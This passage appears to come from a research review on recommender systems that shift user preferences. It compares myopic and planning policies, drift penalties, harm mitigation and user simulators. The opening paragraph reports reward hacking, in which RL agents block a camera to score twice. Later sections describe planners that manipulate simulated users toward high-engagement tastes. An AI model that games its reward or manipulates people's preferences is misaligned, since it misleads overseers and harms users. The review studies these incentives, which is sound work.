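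Approval that doesn't depend on outcomes has proved hard to learn. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used another of the original experiments, a grid game in which an agent can block a camera to score twice. In the data released with the original work, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases, and those trained with MONA and perfect approval never did. Heath replaced the perfect approval with classifiers trained on examples. In the best run the agent never cheated either, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval. These were mostly single runs of at most 3,072 training steps, while the original used about a million. Heath also points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. He suggests content recommendation as a future test, and expects the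 main difficulty to be finding an approval signal that captures "genuine user value" instead of engagement.

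## How myopic recommenders shift preferences without planning to

A fully myopic recommender can still change what people like through a feedback loop. It shows a user the items they currently like most. Seeing those items makes the user like them more, so they become an even safer choice for the next slate. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) calls the strengthening of an interest through repeated exposure an "echo chamber" and the narrowing of what the system shows a "filter bubble".

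Several mathematical models of this loop predict different outcomes because they are based on different assumptions about how being shown an item once affects a person.

### Interests that run away

In the model that Jiang and colleagues simulate, a user has an interest level μ in each item, and clicks on it with probability

φ(μ) = 1/(1 + e^(−μ))

An interest of 0 therefore means a 50% chance of a click. If the user clicks, μ rises by δ, a fixed number for each item. If the user ignores the item, μ falls by δ. The expected change from one showing is

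δφ(μ) − δ(1 − φ(μ)) = δ(2φ(μ) − 1)

For an item with δ = 0.01, the chance of a click at μ = 1 is 0.73, and interest rises by an average of 0.0046 per showing. At μ = −1, it falls by the same amount on average. Interests tend to keep moving away from 0.

Jiang and colleagues call an interest degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from where it began. They prove that this happens permanently under fairly mild conditions: the system keeps showing the item, no single step is too large, and the average step is clearly upward at high interest and clearly downward at low interest. μ has no upper limit, but the only effect of such a move on behaviour is that the chance of a click approaches 1 or 0.

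Interest can settle instead in a simpler version, where each showing changes it from μ to (1 + k)μ + b. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k after repeated showings. Unless interest starts exactly at that value, it moves ever further from it when k is positive, and swings back and forth ever more widely when k is below −2. Jiang and colleagues conclude that users' own dynamics determine whether interests degenerate, while the recommender determines how fast.

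Their simulation showed one user five items from a catalogue of 100 at each of 5,000 steps. A greedy recommender with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests made those interests drift faster than two standard bandit methods, which had to learn them. Random recommendations caused the slowest drift. Under every method except random choice, the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items. Better prediction therefore sped up the drift, even though no method was rewarded for causing it.

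Adding a little noise to the greedy recommender with perfect knowledge sped up the drift, because the recommender then found items whose appeal grew faster. Adding more noise slowed the drift, but steadily adding new items limited it better. Random choice and a bandit method that always tries new items first both stopped the drift when the catalogue grew with the square root of time. The other bandit method stopped it only when the catalogue grew in proportion to time. The greedy recommender kept recommending the items it ranked highest at every growth rate tested.

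Two features of this set-up limit what we can learn from it about real platforms. First, a click and a non-click have equal and opposite effects, so interest in anything with less than a 50% chance of a click tends to shrink. Clicks are far rarer than that in Kuaishou's data, so this rule would reduce interest in nearly everything there. Second, Jiang and colleagues drew δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so for about half the items, a click makes the user like the item less, as with satiation. They state that interest in every item goes to an extreme, but for these items the average step moves interest back towards 0, so their theorem on permanent drift does not apply to them.

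### Pulled towards some items and pushed away from others

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, model tastes as a direction. A user's preferences p and an item's features q are lists of numbers, both scaled to length 1. The user's rating of the item is p·q, found by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. After each showing,

p ← p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length 1

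where η sets how impressionable the user is. A user who likes the item moves towards it, and one who dislikes it moves away. Psychologists call this biased assimilation.

Suppose Mia rates football at 0.8 and cooking at 0.6, and η is 0.5. The catalogue has one football item, (1, 0), and one cooking item, (0, 1). A myopic policy shows football. The update adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to her football score, giving (1.2, 0.6). This vector has length 1.342, so rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.894, 0.447). Football is now further ahead, and the policy shows it again.

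| Showings of football | Mia's rating of football | Mia's rating of cooking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.894 | 0.447 |
| 2 | 0.949 | 0.316 |
| 3 | 0.976 | 0.217 |
| 4 | 0.989 | 0.147 |

Each showing divides the ratio of cooking to football by 1 + η, here 1.5, so Mia ends up at (1, 0), with no interest in cooking. (The proof in the paper gives this rate, though the exponent in the proposition itself lacks a factor of 2.)

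Tom starts with the opposite tastes, 0.6 for football and 0.8 for cooking, and the policy shows him cooking. The similarity between the two users, measured by the same product, falls from 0.96 to 0.29 in four steps. If the catalogue had only football, Tom would move towards football too, and their similarity would rise to 0.99. The same policy therefore makes users more or less alike depending on what is in the catalogue. Dean and Morgenstern call it "mode collapse" when the users nearest to each item lose their other tastes.

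Users' preferences can split even without personalisation. If a third user slightly dislikes football, repeatedly showing them football pushes their rating of it towards −1. Dean and Morgenstern took their update rule from work by Hązła and colleagues, who showed that a population receiving identical content almost surely divides into two opposite camps.

Planning could add almost nothing to Mia's ratings. The highest possible rating is 1 at every step, and the myopic policy's total shortfall is only about 0.4, however long she uses the service. Nearly all of that shortfall occurs in the first few steps. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the total shortfall stays below a fixed limit whenever the system keeps showing one item that the user initially likes.

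They are more interested in how a system could leave preferences alone. They propose choosing at random from items that surround the user's initial tastes, because a user who is always shown the closest item drifts towards it. Suppose two items lie on opposite sides of a user's tastes and she rates each at 0.87. If the system shows both equally often, their pulls cancel on average and she stays roughly where she is. A myopic policy would show one of them first, which would break the tie, and then stick with it as her rating climbed towards 1. The platform therefore loses some engagement by keeping her tastes stable. The method also requires a good estimate of her initial tastes, suitable items on all sides of them, and a user who becomes less impressionable over time.

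### How much exploration changes the outcome

In Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, people move towards whatever they see, whether or not they like it:

ψ ← ψ + β(w − ψ)

Here ψ is the user's preferences, w is the features of the item shown, and β is a fraction that shrinks with time. The recommender is a bandit that wrongly assumes preferences are fixed, and its objective doesn't include later steps. It shows each item with probability proportional to e^(a × estimated appeal). When a is 0 it chooses at random, and when a is large it nearly always shows the item with the highest estimated appeal.

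A user's preferences come to rest when they equal the average of the items the policy shows them. Lankireddy and colleagues prove that there is only one such point if

a < 2/‖W‖²

where ‖W‖ is a measure of the catalogue that grows as it gains more items with similar features. Below this limit, everyone ends up with the same preferences, wherever they began. With a large enough a, there can be several resting points, and users gather in groups around different items.

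With just football and cooking, ‖W‖ is 1 and the limit is 2. If y is the user's preference for football and 1 − y their preference for cooking, the resting points satisfy

y = 1/(1 + e^(−a(2y − 1)))

At a = 1, the only solution is y = 0.5, so Mia and Tom both end up indifferent between the topics. At a = 4, Mia settles at about 0.98 and Tom at about 0.02. The midpoint also solves the equation at a = 4, but even the slightest lean towards either topic grows, so it is a counterexample to Lankireddy and colleagues' claim that every resting point is stable. Their limit is also conservative, since in their own three-item example it guarantees a single resting point only for a below 1, yet users still converged at a = 7 and first split at a = 8.

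At these resting points, the bandit's estimates can match users' preferences exactly, even though it wrongly treats them as fixed. A recommender may therefore be accurate partly because its users' preferences have shifted to match its recommendations.

Errors can also make users' preferences more alike. In a simulation with three users, two had nearly identical profiles in the system's records. When one of the pair made only 2% of all visits, the system treated that user like the other and gave them similar recommendations, so their preferences converged. The system learned to tell them apart when both visited often, and their preferences then diverged.

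De Pasquale and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for opinions. A system that always matches a user's current opinion drives users to extremes, and mixing in other content reduces this. They assume that engagement rises with agreement, so mixing in other content also lowers engagement.

### Conditions for splitting, converging and staying put

| Model | Always showing the best match | Choosing at random | What keeps users near their starting point |
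|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Interest in a few items grows without limit | Interests still run away, but slowly | A catalogue that grows fast enough |
| Dean and Morgenstern | Users collapse onto their nearest item, so they split if those items differ and converge if they share one | Users move towards the catalogue's dominant theme or its opposite | A mixture of items surrounding their initial tastes |
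| Lankireddy and colleagues | Users form groups around different items | Everyone reaches the same average taste | Nothing, unless they start at a resting point |

Random recommendations shift users' preferences in all of these models. If Lankireddy's rule were correct, a penalty based on the natural-shift baseline would treat it as natural for everyone's preferences to converge on the average of the catalogue.

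### Users who limit their own drift

People can also respond to a recommender by clicking less. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) compares users with a fixed policy, who click with the same probability at every step, to users with an adaptive policy, who lower that probability whenever their opinion has moved too far from where it began.

Let x₀ be the initial opinion, x the current one and u the stance of the recommendation. Ignoring the influence of friends, the next opinion is

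αx₀ + βx + (1 − α − β)u after a click

(αx₀ + βx)/(α + β) without a click

The constants α and β set how strongly the user's initial and current opinions limit changes in their opinion. Suppose α = 0.3, β = 0.2, the user's opinion starts at 0, and the platform always recommends content at 1. The adaptive user also starts by clicking on everything, but halves their click probability each time their opinion is 0.3 or higher.

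| Expected opinion | After 1 step | After 2 | After 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy, always clicking | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.625 |
| Adaptive policy | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0 |

Both users move equally far at first, because the adaptive user reacts only after drifting. Later, the adaptive user returns to the starting point while the fixed user stays well away from it. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that the adaptive user's click probability falls to zero in the long run if constant clicking would push them past their tolerance. The user then gets none of the content's benefits, so in this example adapting is better for the user in the long run only if they give content less than about 38% of the weight and keeping their opinion the rest. In a social network, friends who still click can pass on the platform's influence, so the adaptive user may never fully return.

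The study does not test the planning horizon. "Fixed" and "adaptive" describe the users' clicking rules. In the mathematical analysis, the platform always shows the same content, and in the simulations it mostly repeats whatever has had the best click rate so far.

### Planning under the same dynamics

Researchers have rarely compared myopic and planning recommenders under identical opinion dynamics. The simulation by Jiang and colleagues comes closest to such a comparison. Alongside the greedy recommender, they tested an "Optimal Oracle" that always shows the five items with the largest δ. They describe the oracle as maximising long-run engagement, and it caused the fastest drift.

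It is only a rough stand-in for a planner, because it ignores whether the user likes those items, and the user came to strongly dislike some of them. A real planner would prefer items that the user already likes and whose appeal grows quickly. It would probably still cause faster drift than the greedy recommender, which chooses items regardless of how fast their appeal will grow.

Model predictive control is another way to vary the horizon. The controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first step, then plans again. *Innovation diffusion dynamics toward long-term behavioral shifts* (2025) uses it to nudge a population towards a new technology on a limited budget, with horizons of 5 and 20 steps. Under an older model of opinion change, the controller spent more slowly with the longer horizon because it predicted that enthusiasm would fade once the money ran out. Under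 the paper's own model, the horizon made little difference. The restraint under the older model came from saving a budget for persuasion, which a recommender doesn't usually have.

A planner has a better reason for restraint when its objective penalises drift. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, design a recommender that plans over an infinite horizon for people who influence one another. It earns reward when recommendations agree with users' opinions, and pays for polarisation, for strong recommendations and for moving opinions away from where they would settle by themselves. They prove that the problem is well behaved if the penalties on polarisation and drift together exceed

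(engagement weight)²/(4 × weight on strong recommendations)

If engagement counts for too much, opinions can grow without bound, or there may be no best recommendation at all.

A stripped-down version with one user and one topic can be solved by hand, and allows a comparison with a myopic policy. Let x be the opinion, with 0 as neutral, and u the stance of the recommendation. The running cost is

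−3xu + u² + d(x − x₀)²

where d is the penalty on drift. The opinion changes at the rate (x₀ − x) + (u − x), so the user's original view and the recommendation both pull on it.

A myopic policy minimises the cost at each instant. The current recommendation can't alter the current opinion, so the drift penalty doesn't affect what the policy recommends. The policy picks u = 1.5x, which is slightly more extreme than the user's current opinion x, and the opinion settles at 2x₀.

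The planner takes into account where the opinion will settle. Holding it at x requires u = 2x − x₀. Substituting this into the cost and minimising gives

x = x₀(2d + 1)/(2d − 4)

For a user who starts at 0.2, the two policies compare as follows:

| Drift penalty d | Final opinion, myopic | Final opinion, planning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

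With no penalty, the planner's cost function keeps decreasing as the opinion becomes more extreme, so there is no best stopping point. Mariano and Frasca's condition requires d to exceed 2.25, but the planner causes less drift than the myopic policy only when d exceeds 4.5. Between those values, the system is stable but planning causes more drift, so meeting the stability condition is not enough to show that a planning recommender shifts its users' opinions less than a myopic one.

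In their follow-up, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), Mariano and Frasca compare recommenders that have access to all the opinions in the network with ones that have access to only some. All of them plan over an infinite horizon, so the comparison doesn't show how much planning contributes.

### Direction without size

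All these results depend on the update rule. Interest keeps growing if exposure strengthens it and settles if exposure wears it out, and the researchers chose these effects instead of measuring them. The rule determines the direction of change, but the speed depends on constants that these studies did not estimate from people. In Mia's case, with η = 0.5, four showings of football cut her rating of cooking from 0.6 to 0.15. With η = 0.005, the same change would take about 325 showings, and over that time friends, news and boredom would also have affected what she liked.

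## What changes when the penalised objective is planned for

A slate can change only the preferences a user will have at the next step, not those they bring to it. The penalty for the change therefore also comes later, so a policy with γ = 0 ignores it and can keep causing shifts that its own objective penalises.

In an invented two-day example, a system must choose today between slates P and Q. The user's preferences have not moved yet, so today's scores depend only on engagement. By tomorrow, P will have moved the user's preferences far from the baseline, and Q only a little.

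| Slate | Score today | Engagement tomorrow | Penalty tomorrow | Total without the penalty | Total with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Q | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

With the penalty, tomorrow's score is 0.9 after P and 1.1 after Q. The myopic policy picks P with or without the penalty, because P scores higher today. A planner with γ = 1 picks P without the penalty, because shifting the user raises the total score, but picks Q with it. It would pick Q at any γ above 0.5, because tomorrow's discounted gain of 0.2γ then exceeds today's loss of 0.1.

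### A simulated world with two attractors

In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues compared myopic and planning policies, each with and without the penalty, on simulated users. Preferences and items are directions on a circle, measured in degrees. The engagement value of an item is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preferences, so it is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. Users' initial preferences are centred around 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°, and the items are spread evenly around the circle.

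A slate in this world is a mixture of content. The recommender has six to choose from, each centred on a different direction with a standard deviation of 60°, so even a slate with a clear theme contains a good deal of other material. The user must pick something, and the chance of picking item x is proportional to

(share of x in the slate) × e^(β × engagement value of x)

where β sets how reliably users pick what they like. Carroll and colleagues made β depend on the user's preferences, with one peak of 1 at 80° and a higher peak of 4 at 270°. If a slate contained all content in equal shares, this formula would give a user at 80° an average engagement value of about 0.45, and a user at 270° about 0.86. Users at 270° are more predictable and so more profitable, which builds Russell's worry about manipulation into the simulation.

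After each slate, preferences change in two stages:

1. The user forms an expectation about future slates, in proportion to the cube of each item's share in the current one. If football has twice the share of cooking today, the user expects eight times as much football as cooking tomorrow. This represents availability bias, the tendency to overestimate whatever comes easily to mind.
2. The user adopts new preferences, with a better chance of adopting ones that suit the expected slates. To value a possible set of preferences, the user considers the items they would then pick. How their present self would rate those items counts for 0.9, and how their new self would rate them counts for 0.1.

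Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. Under random slates, users' preferences stay fairly spread out but drift mainly towards 80°. A recommender that keeps serving slates with a different theme can lead users to expect that theme and adapt to it.

All four policies used the same training code, with γ set to 0 for the myopic ones and 0.99 for the planning ones. Each policy could remember past interactions and received estimates of the user's initial, current and natural-shift preferences. Carroll and colleagues calculated these estimates with full knowledge of how the simulated users worked.

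### Results for the four policies

The scores are totals for each simulated run, averaged over 1,000 runs. The last column is the penalised objective, with its three terms weighted equally.

| Policy | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural-shift preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
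| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Planning lowers the sum by about 3.4 without the penalty but raises it by about 3.2 with the penalty. The penalty raises the sum by 9.7 for a planning policy, compared with 3.2 for a myopic one.

The unpenalised planner gets the most engagement by concentrating users' preferences near 270°. Content there is 140° from where users started, so their original selves would rate it at about −0.77. It is 170° from 80°, where many of them would have drifted under random slates, and users at 80° would rate it at about −0.98. The totals under the two baselines are less extreme than these ratings because users take time to move and the slates are mixed. The unpenalised myopic policy pushes users in the same direction, but much less strongly.

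The distance from the natural shift (engagement minus the natural-shift value) is 3.7 for the unpenalised myopic policy and 8.6 for the unpenalised planner. The penalty reduces this distance only to 3.1 for the myopic policy, but to 0.7 for the planner.

### Why the penalty helps even when γ = 0

The penalty had no effect on the myopic policy in the two-day example, but it raised that policy's sum in the simulation. The example covers only the first choice, before any shift has occurred. Once a user's preferences have moved away from the baselines, the penalty depends on which item the system shows now, so a myopic policy can respond to it.

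Suppose a user's preferences started at 130° and have reached 200° on the way to 270°, but would have been at 80° under random slates. An item at 200° gets a rating of 1 from the current user, 0.34 from the initial one and −0.5 from the natural-shift one, a total of 0.84. An item at 135° gets 0.42, 1.00 and 0.57, a total of 1.99. The unpenalised myopic policy would favour the item at 200°, while the penalised one would favour the item at 135°, which is close to the user's original preferences.

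The penalised myopic policy therefore reacts to a shift after it has happened. The planner can also account for how today's slate will affect the scores available later. With the same two baselines, the best possible total for a single item is 2.75 if the user is still at 130°, 1.99 at 200° and 0.89 at 270°. Letting a user drift to 270° would reduce the planner's score at every later step, so preventing the drift early can raise its total score even if it loses some engagement.

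The planner therefore still has an incentive to influence users, but in a different direction. In this example it can score highest, with a total of 2.81, when the user is at 105°, halfway between the two baselines. If a user's preferences were moving elsewhere for good reasons, the score would fall, and the planner would gain by turning them back. The path-specific objective of Farquhar and colleagues would not give the planner an incentive to do this.

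The results show a possible sign of this problem. The items that users picked under the penalised planner score 6.21 by their initial preferences but only 5.28 by their current ones. Some of that gap may come from the random element in the preference rule, which shifts users' tastes whatever the recommender does. But a gap would also be expected if the system kept recommending items that suited users' old tastes after those tastes had changed.

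### What the penalty costs in engagement

Penalising the planner lowers its engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but few companies would agree. An operator moving from the unpenalised myopic policy to the penalised planner would lose less, about 8%. Even that is large compared with the effects in live tests. Spotify's shelf experiment raised podcast listening by 1.7%, although simulated engagement and minutes of listening are not directly comparable.

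The penalised myopic policy gets more engagement than the unpenalised one, 6.20 against 5.71, even though only the unpenalised policy was trained on engagement alone. This can happen because choosing the best slate at each step need not produce the highest total, as in the four-step example. Carroll and colleagues say only that a myopic policy pursues the penalised objective greedily, which leads to "somewhat arbitrary behavior".

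Any further explanation is an inference. Serving content closer to users' earlier tastes may have happened to make them easier to please later. Training may also have produced a better policy by luck. The standard errors are all below 0.1, so chance differences between simulated users cannot explain the gap, but those errors do not measure how much the result would vary if the policies were retrained.

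Whether the penalised planner's extra safety is worth its cost depends on how much the baselines count. Suppose engagement has a weight of 1 and each baseline a weight of w. If the four trained policies stay as they are, the highest score goes to:

- the unpenalised planner when w is below about 0.16;
- the penalised myopic policy when w is between about 0.16 and 0.23;
- the penalised planner when w is above about 0.23.

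The experiment used w = 1, but the penalised planner would keep its lead even if each baseline counted for only a quarter as much as engagement. Policies trained with lower weights would behave differently, and Carroll and colleagues did not test any. The unpenalised planner's disadvantage is less robust, because that planner scores below the unpenalised myopic policy only when w exceeds about 0.34.

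### Weaknesses of the comparison

The penalty terms used in training are also used to evaluate the policies. Of the four policies, only the penalised planner was trained to maximise the long-run sum, so its first place on that sum mainly confirms that training worked and is not independent evidence that users were better off. The less predictable findings are that planning without the penalty did worse on the sum than myopic training, and that a myopic policy with the penalty still scored more than three points below the penalised planner.

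The simulation is also set up so that manipulation increases engagement. The recommender can steer users to the high-engagement attractor within a run, and users cannot leave. All users also start in the same region, far from that attractor. If they had started at 270°, most of the conflict between engagement and the baselines would probably have disappeared, along with much of the difference between the policies. The planner's advantage could also shrink if it did not have near-perfect estimates of users' preferences.

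The study compares only γ = 0 and γ = 0.99, so it doesn't show whether a horizon of two or three steps would capture most of the benefit of planning while making the system easier to train and check. The table also omits the random recommender, whose distance from the natural shift is zero by definition. Without its scores, a reader cannot tell how much of the penalised planner's result comes from choosing slates well and how much a policy could achieve by choosing them at random.

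The comparison also covers only one environment. Carroll and colleagues trained further policies on a learned model of the users, but all of them were planning policies, so the table is their only comparison of penalised policies at both horizons. No other team appears to have published a replication.

### A later test with harmful content

The closest later study penalises harm instead of preference shifts. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, model a platform that never recommends harmful items. At each step, a user either accepts one of the recommendations or ignores them all and picks from everything available, including the harmful items.

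Let p be the chance that the user accepts a recommendation, h the share of free choices that are harmful, and λ the weight on harm. The platform maximises

p − λ(1 − p)h = (1 + λh)p − λh

If preferences never change, h is fixed, and the right-hand side rises with p for any value of λ. The best policy is therefore to recommend the items the user is most likely to click. Chee and colleagues prove that this policy remains optimal however large the penalty is. The penalty doesn't change the policy because getting a click is already the best way to keep the user from going elsewhere.

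The result changes when recommendations change what people want. Suppose λ is 10, item X has a 0.8 chance of a click, item Y has a 0.7 chance, and h is 0.3. X scores 0.2 and Y scores −0.2. But if X resembles the harmful content and over time raises h to 0.4, while Y lowers it to 0.2, then X's long-run score is 0 and Y's is 0.1. A policy that treats the user as fixed keeps showing X, even though Y scores higher in the long run.

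Updating the user's profile regularly does not solve this. Chee and colleagues analyse a procedure that finds the best policy for the current profile, works out the profile that policy would produce, finds the best policy for the new profile, and repeats. Each round treats the profile as fixed, so λ never influences the recommendations. They prove that the outcome can fall short of the best policy by any amount. Platforms that retrain a myopic model on fresh data therefore cannot assume that it will adapt to the changes it has caused in its users.

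The theorem and the simulation by Carroll and colleagues suggest that a penalty can affect a myopic policy only if it ranks the available slates differently than engagement at the current step does. The penalty on preference shifts does this once a user's preferences have moved. The penalty on harm never does, because the slate most likely to get a click also has the lowest immediate risk.

Chee and colleagues then compared policies on films, using MovieLens ratings to build profiles for 100 films and 100 users in each of five genres. They counted a film as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "severe" in any category, such as violence or profanity. After each film, the simulated user's profile moved towards that film and, less strongly, back towards the user's inherent tastes. The table lists the chance of a click first and the chance of a harmful choice second, both after users' tastes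 have settled.

| Genre | Accounts for changing tastes | Treats tastes as fixed but updates them | Uses initial tastes throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.810 / 0.055 | 0.774 / 0.070 | 0.778 / 0.071 |
| Adventure | 0.676 / 0.041 | 0.666 / 0.045 | 0.645 / 0.048 |
| Comedy | 0.717 / 0.045 | 0.684 / 0.054 | 0.645 / 0.062 |
| Fantasy | 0.649 / 0.034 | 0.662 / 0.034 | 0.603 / 0.040 |
| Sci-fi | 0.812 / 0.037 | 0.742 / 0.055 | 0.749 / 0.054 |

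The policy that accounted for changing tastes reduced harmful choices by 15–31% compared with the policy that used initial tastes throughout, and raised clicks in every genre. In fantasy, the policy that updated its profiles got slightly more clicks with the same amount of harm, although Chee and colleagues say that accounting for changing tastes did better than every alternative on both measures in all five genres. Their headline improvement of up to 77% is relative to random recommendations. The largest improvement in the overall objective over the policy that used initial tastes was about 37%, in sci-fi.

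Here planning reduced harm without the loss of engagement that Carroll and colleagues found, but it did so by changing people's tastes. The policy chose films that were unlike the harmful ones and that users would come to like more. A penalty on preference shifts would have counted against those choices. A designer who wants to keep people away from harmful content and one who wants to leave their preferences alone may both want a planner, but they would train it to do different things.

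The size of the benefit depends on how easily users change. In their main experiment, Chee and colleagues assumed that a harmless film moved the user's profile halfway towards itself, apart from the pull of inherent tastes. The advantage of accounting for change shrank when they strengthened that pull and grew when they increased the weight on harm. Their policy also requires the rule by which users change, which no platform has.

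### Other penalties and horizons

*Harm Mitigation* scores a policy only by where users end up. *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (2024) does the same with an objective that combines clicks and polarisation. Its recommender has no access to users' opinions or the rule by which they change, so it learns from clicks alone. To make this workable, the paper assumes that opinions settle before each new round of recommendations, which it describes as a common assumption in the field. Scoring policies this way counts the delayed effects that a myopic policy misses but ignores what happens on the way, so a year of extreme content would not affect the score if the user's opinions later settled back.

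In their follow-up paper, Mariano and Frasca criticise existing remedies for polarisation more broadly, as afterthoughts that are usually myopic, based on logged data and aimed at symptoms. They argue that these remedies make the platform perform worse and add to the harm. Their drift penalty resembles the natural-shift baseline, but they apply it only to planners.

A digital healthcare study partly fills the gap between γ = 0 and γ = 0.99. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) compares methods for choosing treatments delivered by software to patients who may stop engaging. The experiments vary the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), from 1 day to 50 days, which corresponds to γ between 0 and 0.98. Over 730 simulated days, myopic methods did well at low discount factors. As γ rose, a planning method with an explicit model of patients began to outperform both the myopic methods and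 the Q-learners, which needed more data to plan over long horizons.

A separate experiment added a penalty whenever patients were in a state that made them likely to disengage. The penalty made planning more important, and the model-based planner did well at every penalty size tested. This agrees with the pattern in the four-policy table, although the penalty is for losing patients, not for changing what they want. The Q-learners' poorer results suggest that a longer horizon helps only if the system can learn the delayed effects from the data it has.

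## Whether simulated users can be trusted

The backlash experiment, the drift models and the four-policy comparison all used simulated users. Logs of past clicks are a poor substitute because they cover only what earlier recommenders showed. Ie and colleagues, who built the simulation platform RecSim, explain that it is hard to use such logs to predict how a very different policy would perform in the long run, partly because the logs omit many of the factors that affect people's choices. Testing the policy on real people is slow and could harm them. A simulator is even harder to avoid with a penalty on preference shifts, because nobody can observe the natural shifts it uses as a baseline.

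Simulators differ mainly in where their rule for preference change comes from. Researchers can write the rule themselves, use a model to infer it from logs, or have a language model play the user and leave the rule implicit.

### Users with hand-written rules

RecSim leaves almost everything to the developer, including what users are like at the start, how they choose from a slate, and how each item they consume changes them. Users' preferences change only if the developer writes a rule that changes them. Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues (2020) describe a successor, RecSim NG, which expresses these rules as networks of probabilities linking a user's state at one step to their state at the next. Developers can combine the parts of a simulation more easily, but they still need a rule for how users change.

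Ie and colleagues say that realistically simulating all user behaviour is not an explicit goal of RecSim. They use RecSim to check whether an algorithm still works under different assumptions about users. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) gives a good reason for not aiming at full realism: building a realistic model of users is at least as hard as building a good recommender. It proposes simulating extreme users to find out how a recommender might behave.

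*User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023), a survey, calls the user models in RecSim and similar toolkits overly simplistic, and *Imitate The World* (2021) objects that RecSim loses its connection to real-world use. These criticisms are serious for forecasting but matter less for conditional questions, such as whether a planner would learn to provoke users if provocation made them click more. Sparr asked a question of this kind, and drew on a published model in which content can pull a user's opinion towards it or push it away. In *SARDINE* (2023), Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues argue that a simulator must include the effect of recommendations on the user, and they compare existing methods in nine simulated environments. A result that held in all nine would depend less on any single assumption about users.

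### Users learned from logs

*Virtual-Taobao* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulator of Taobao shoppers built from records of real customers. One component generates customers whose features match the real population, and another learns to imitate their actions. Neither specifies how recommendations change what a customer wants. Shi and colleagues report that policies trained in the simulator performed better on the live site, which is the strongest kind of validation in this field. This result supports using the simulator to train a shopping search engine, but it doesn't test whether customers' tastes change realistically.

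Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *KuaiSim*, built a simulator from the records of about 27,000 users of the Kuaishou video app. At each step it does the following:

1. A neural network summarises the user's profile and recent history as a list of numbers, which serves as the user's state.
2. From this state and the recommended videos, the simulator calculates the chance of each response, such as a click or a like. It lowers these chances for videos that closely resemble others in the list.
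3. The user loses some patience, and ends the session when patience falls below a threshold.
4. If the session has ended, the simulator draws the number of days until the user returns.

A user's chance of returning the next day is the sum of terms for the user, how much they enjoyed the session and the whole population. If that chance is p, the user returns on day d with probability (1 − p)^(d−1) × p, up to a maximum of ten days. Zhao and colleagues fitted the responses to data, but designers set the starting patience, the rate at which it falls and the leaving threshold by hand. The pseudocode subtracts enjoyment from patience, so good recommendations would make people leave sooner. This is probably a misprint, because the text describes the opposite.

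To validate KuaiSim, Zhao and colleagues measured how well it predicts clicks. Given one video that a user clicked and one that they didn't, it gives the clicked video the higher score about 72% of the time. Their reconstructions of Virtual-Taobao and RecSim scored about 69% and 68% on the same data. RecSim's hand-written design came within about four percentage points of the best learned one, which suggests that predicting the next click is an easy test. Zhao and colleagues also cite the higher rewards that a recommender earned when trained with KuaiSim, but this is weak evidence of realism, since a simulator whose users clicked on everything would produce even higher rewards.

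*Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) reports that clicks in KuaiSim varied little from one user to another, while likes depended more on a user's preferences. If clicks barely depend on preferences, a planner gains little by changing those preferences, so a test that rewarded only clicks could make planning look safer than it is. The researchers also changed the simulator's rule for when users leave, so that session length would depend on how users responded.

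### Learning about a user can look like changing one

KuaiSim recalculates a user's state after every recommendation, so its users respond differently as their history grows, but this does not mean that their preferences have changed. Suppose half of all users click on football clips 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, and nobody's tastes change. A model trained on their logs would correctly predict a 50% chance of a click for a new user. If that user clicks, the next prediction rises to 68%, because the user is now more likely to be a fan. In a simulation, it would look as though one clip had made the user keener on football.

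The click forecasts are still correct in this example, but they can go wrong if the old recommender used information missing from the logs. Suppose it showed football mainly to people who had searched for football, and nobody recorded the searches. In the logs, people who received football clips would go on to click many more. A model might then predict that showing anyone football will make them a fan, and a planner trained on that model would show it to everyone. Kuaishou's dataset reduces this problem because it includes videos that the app showed at random.

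### The learned preference model, step by step

In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues try to learn how preferences change without writing the rule themselves. Their model splits the prediction of a click into a belief about the user and an assumed choice model:

1. A transformer, a type of neural network that processes sequences, receives the user's past slates and choices. It outputs a belief over the user's next preferences, meaning a probability for each set of preferences they might have.
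2. The choice model gives the probability of each item on the next slate under each possible set of preferences. Averaging these probabilities, weighted by the belief, gives the predicted choice.
3. Training adjusts the transformer to give a higher probability to the item that the user actually picked.

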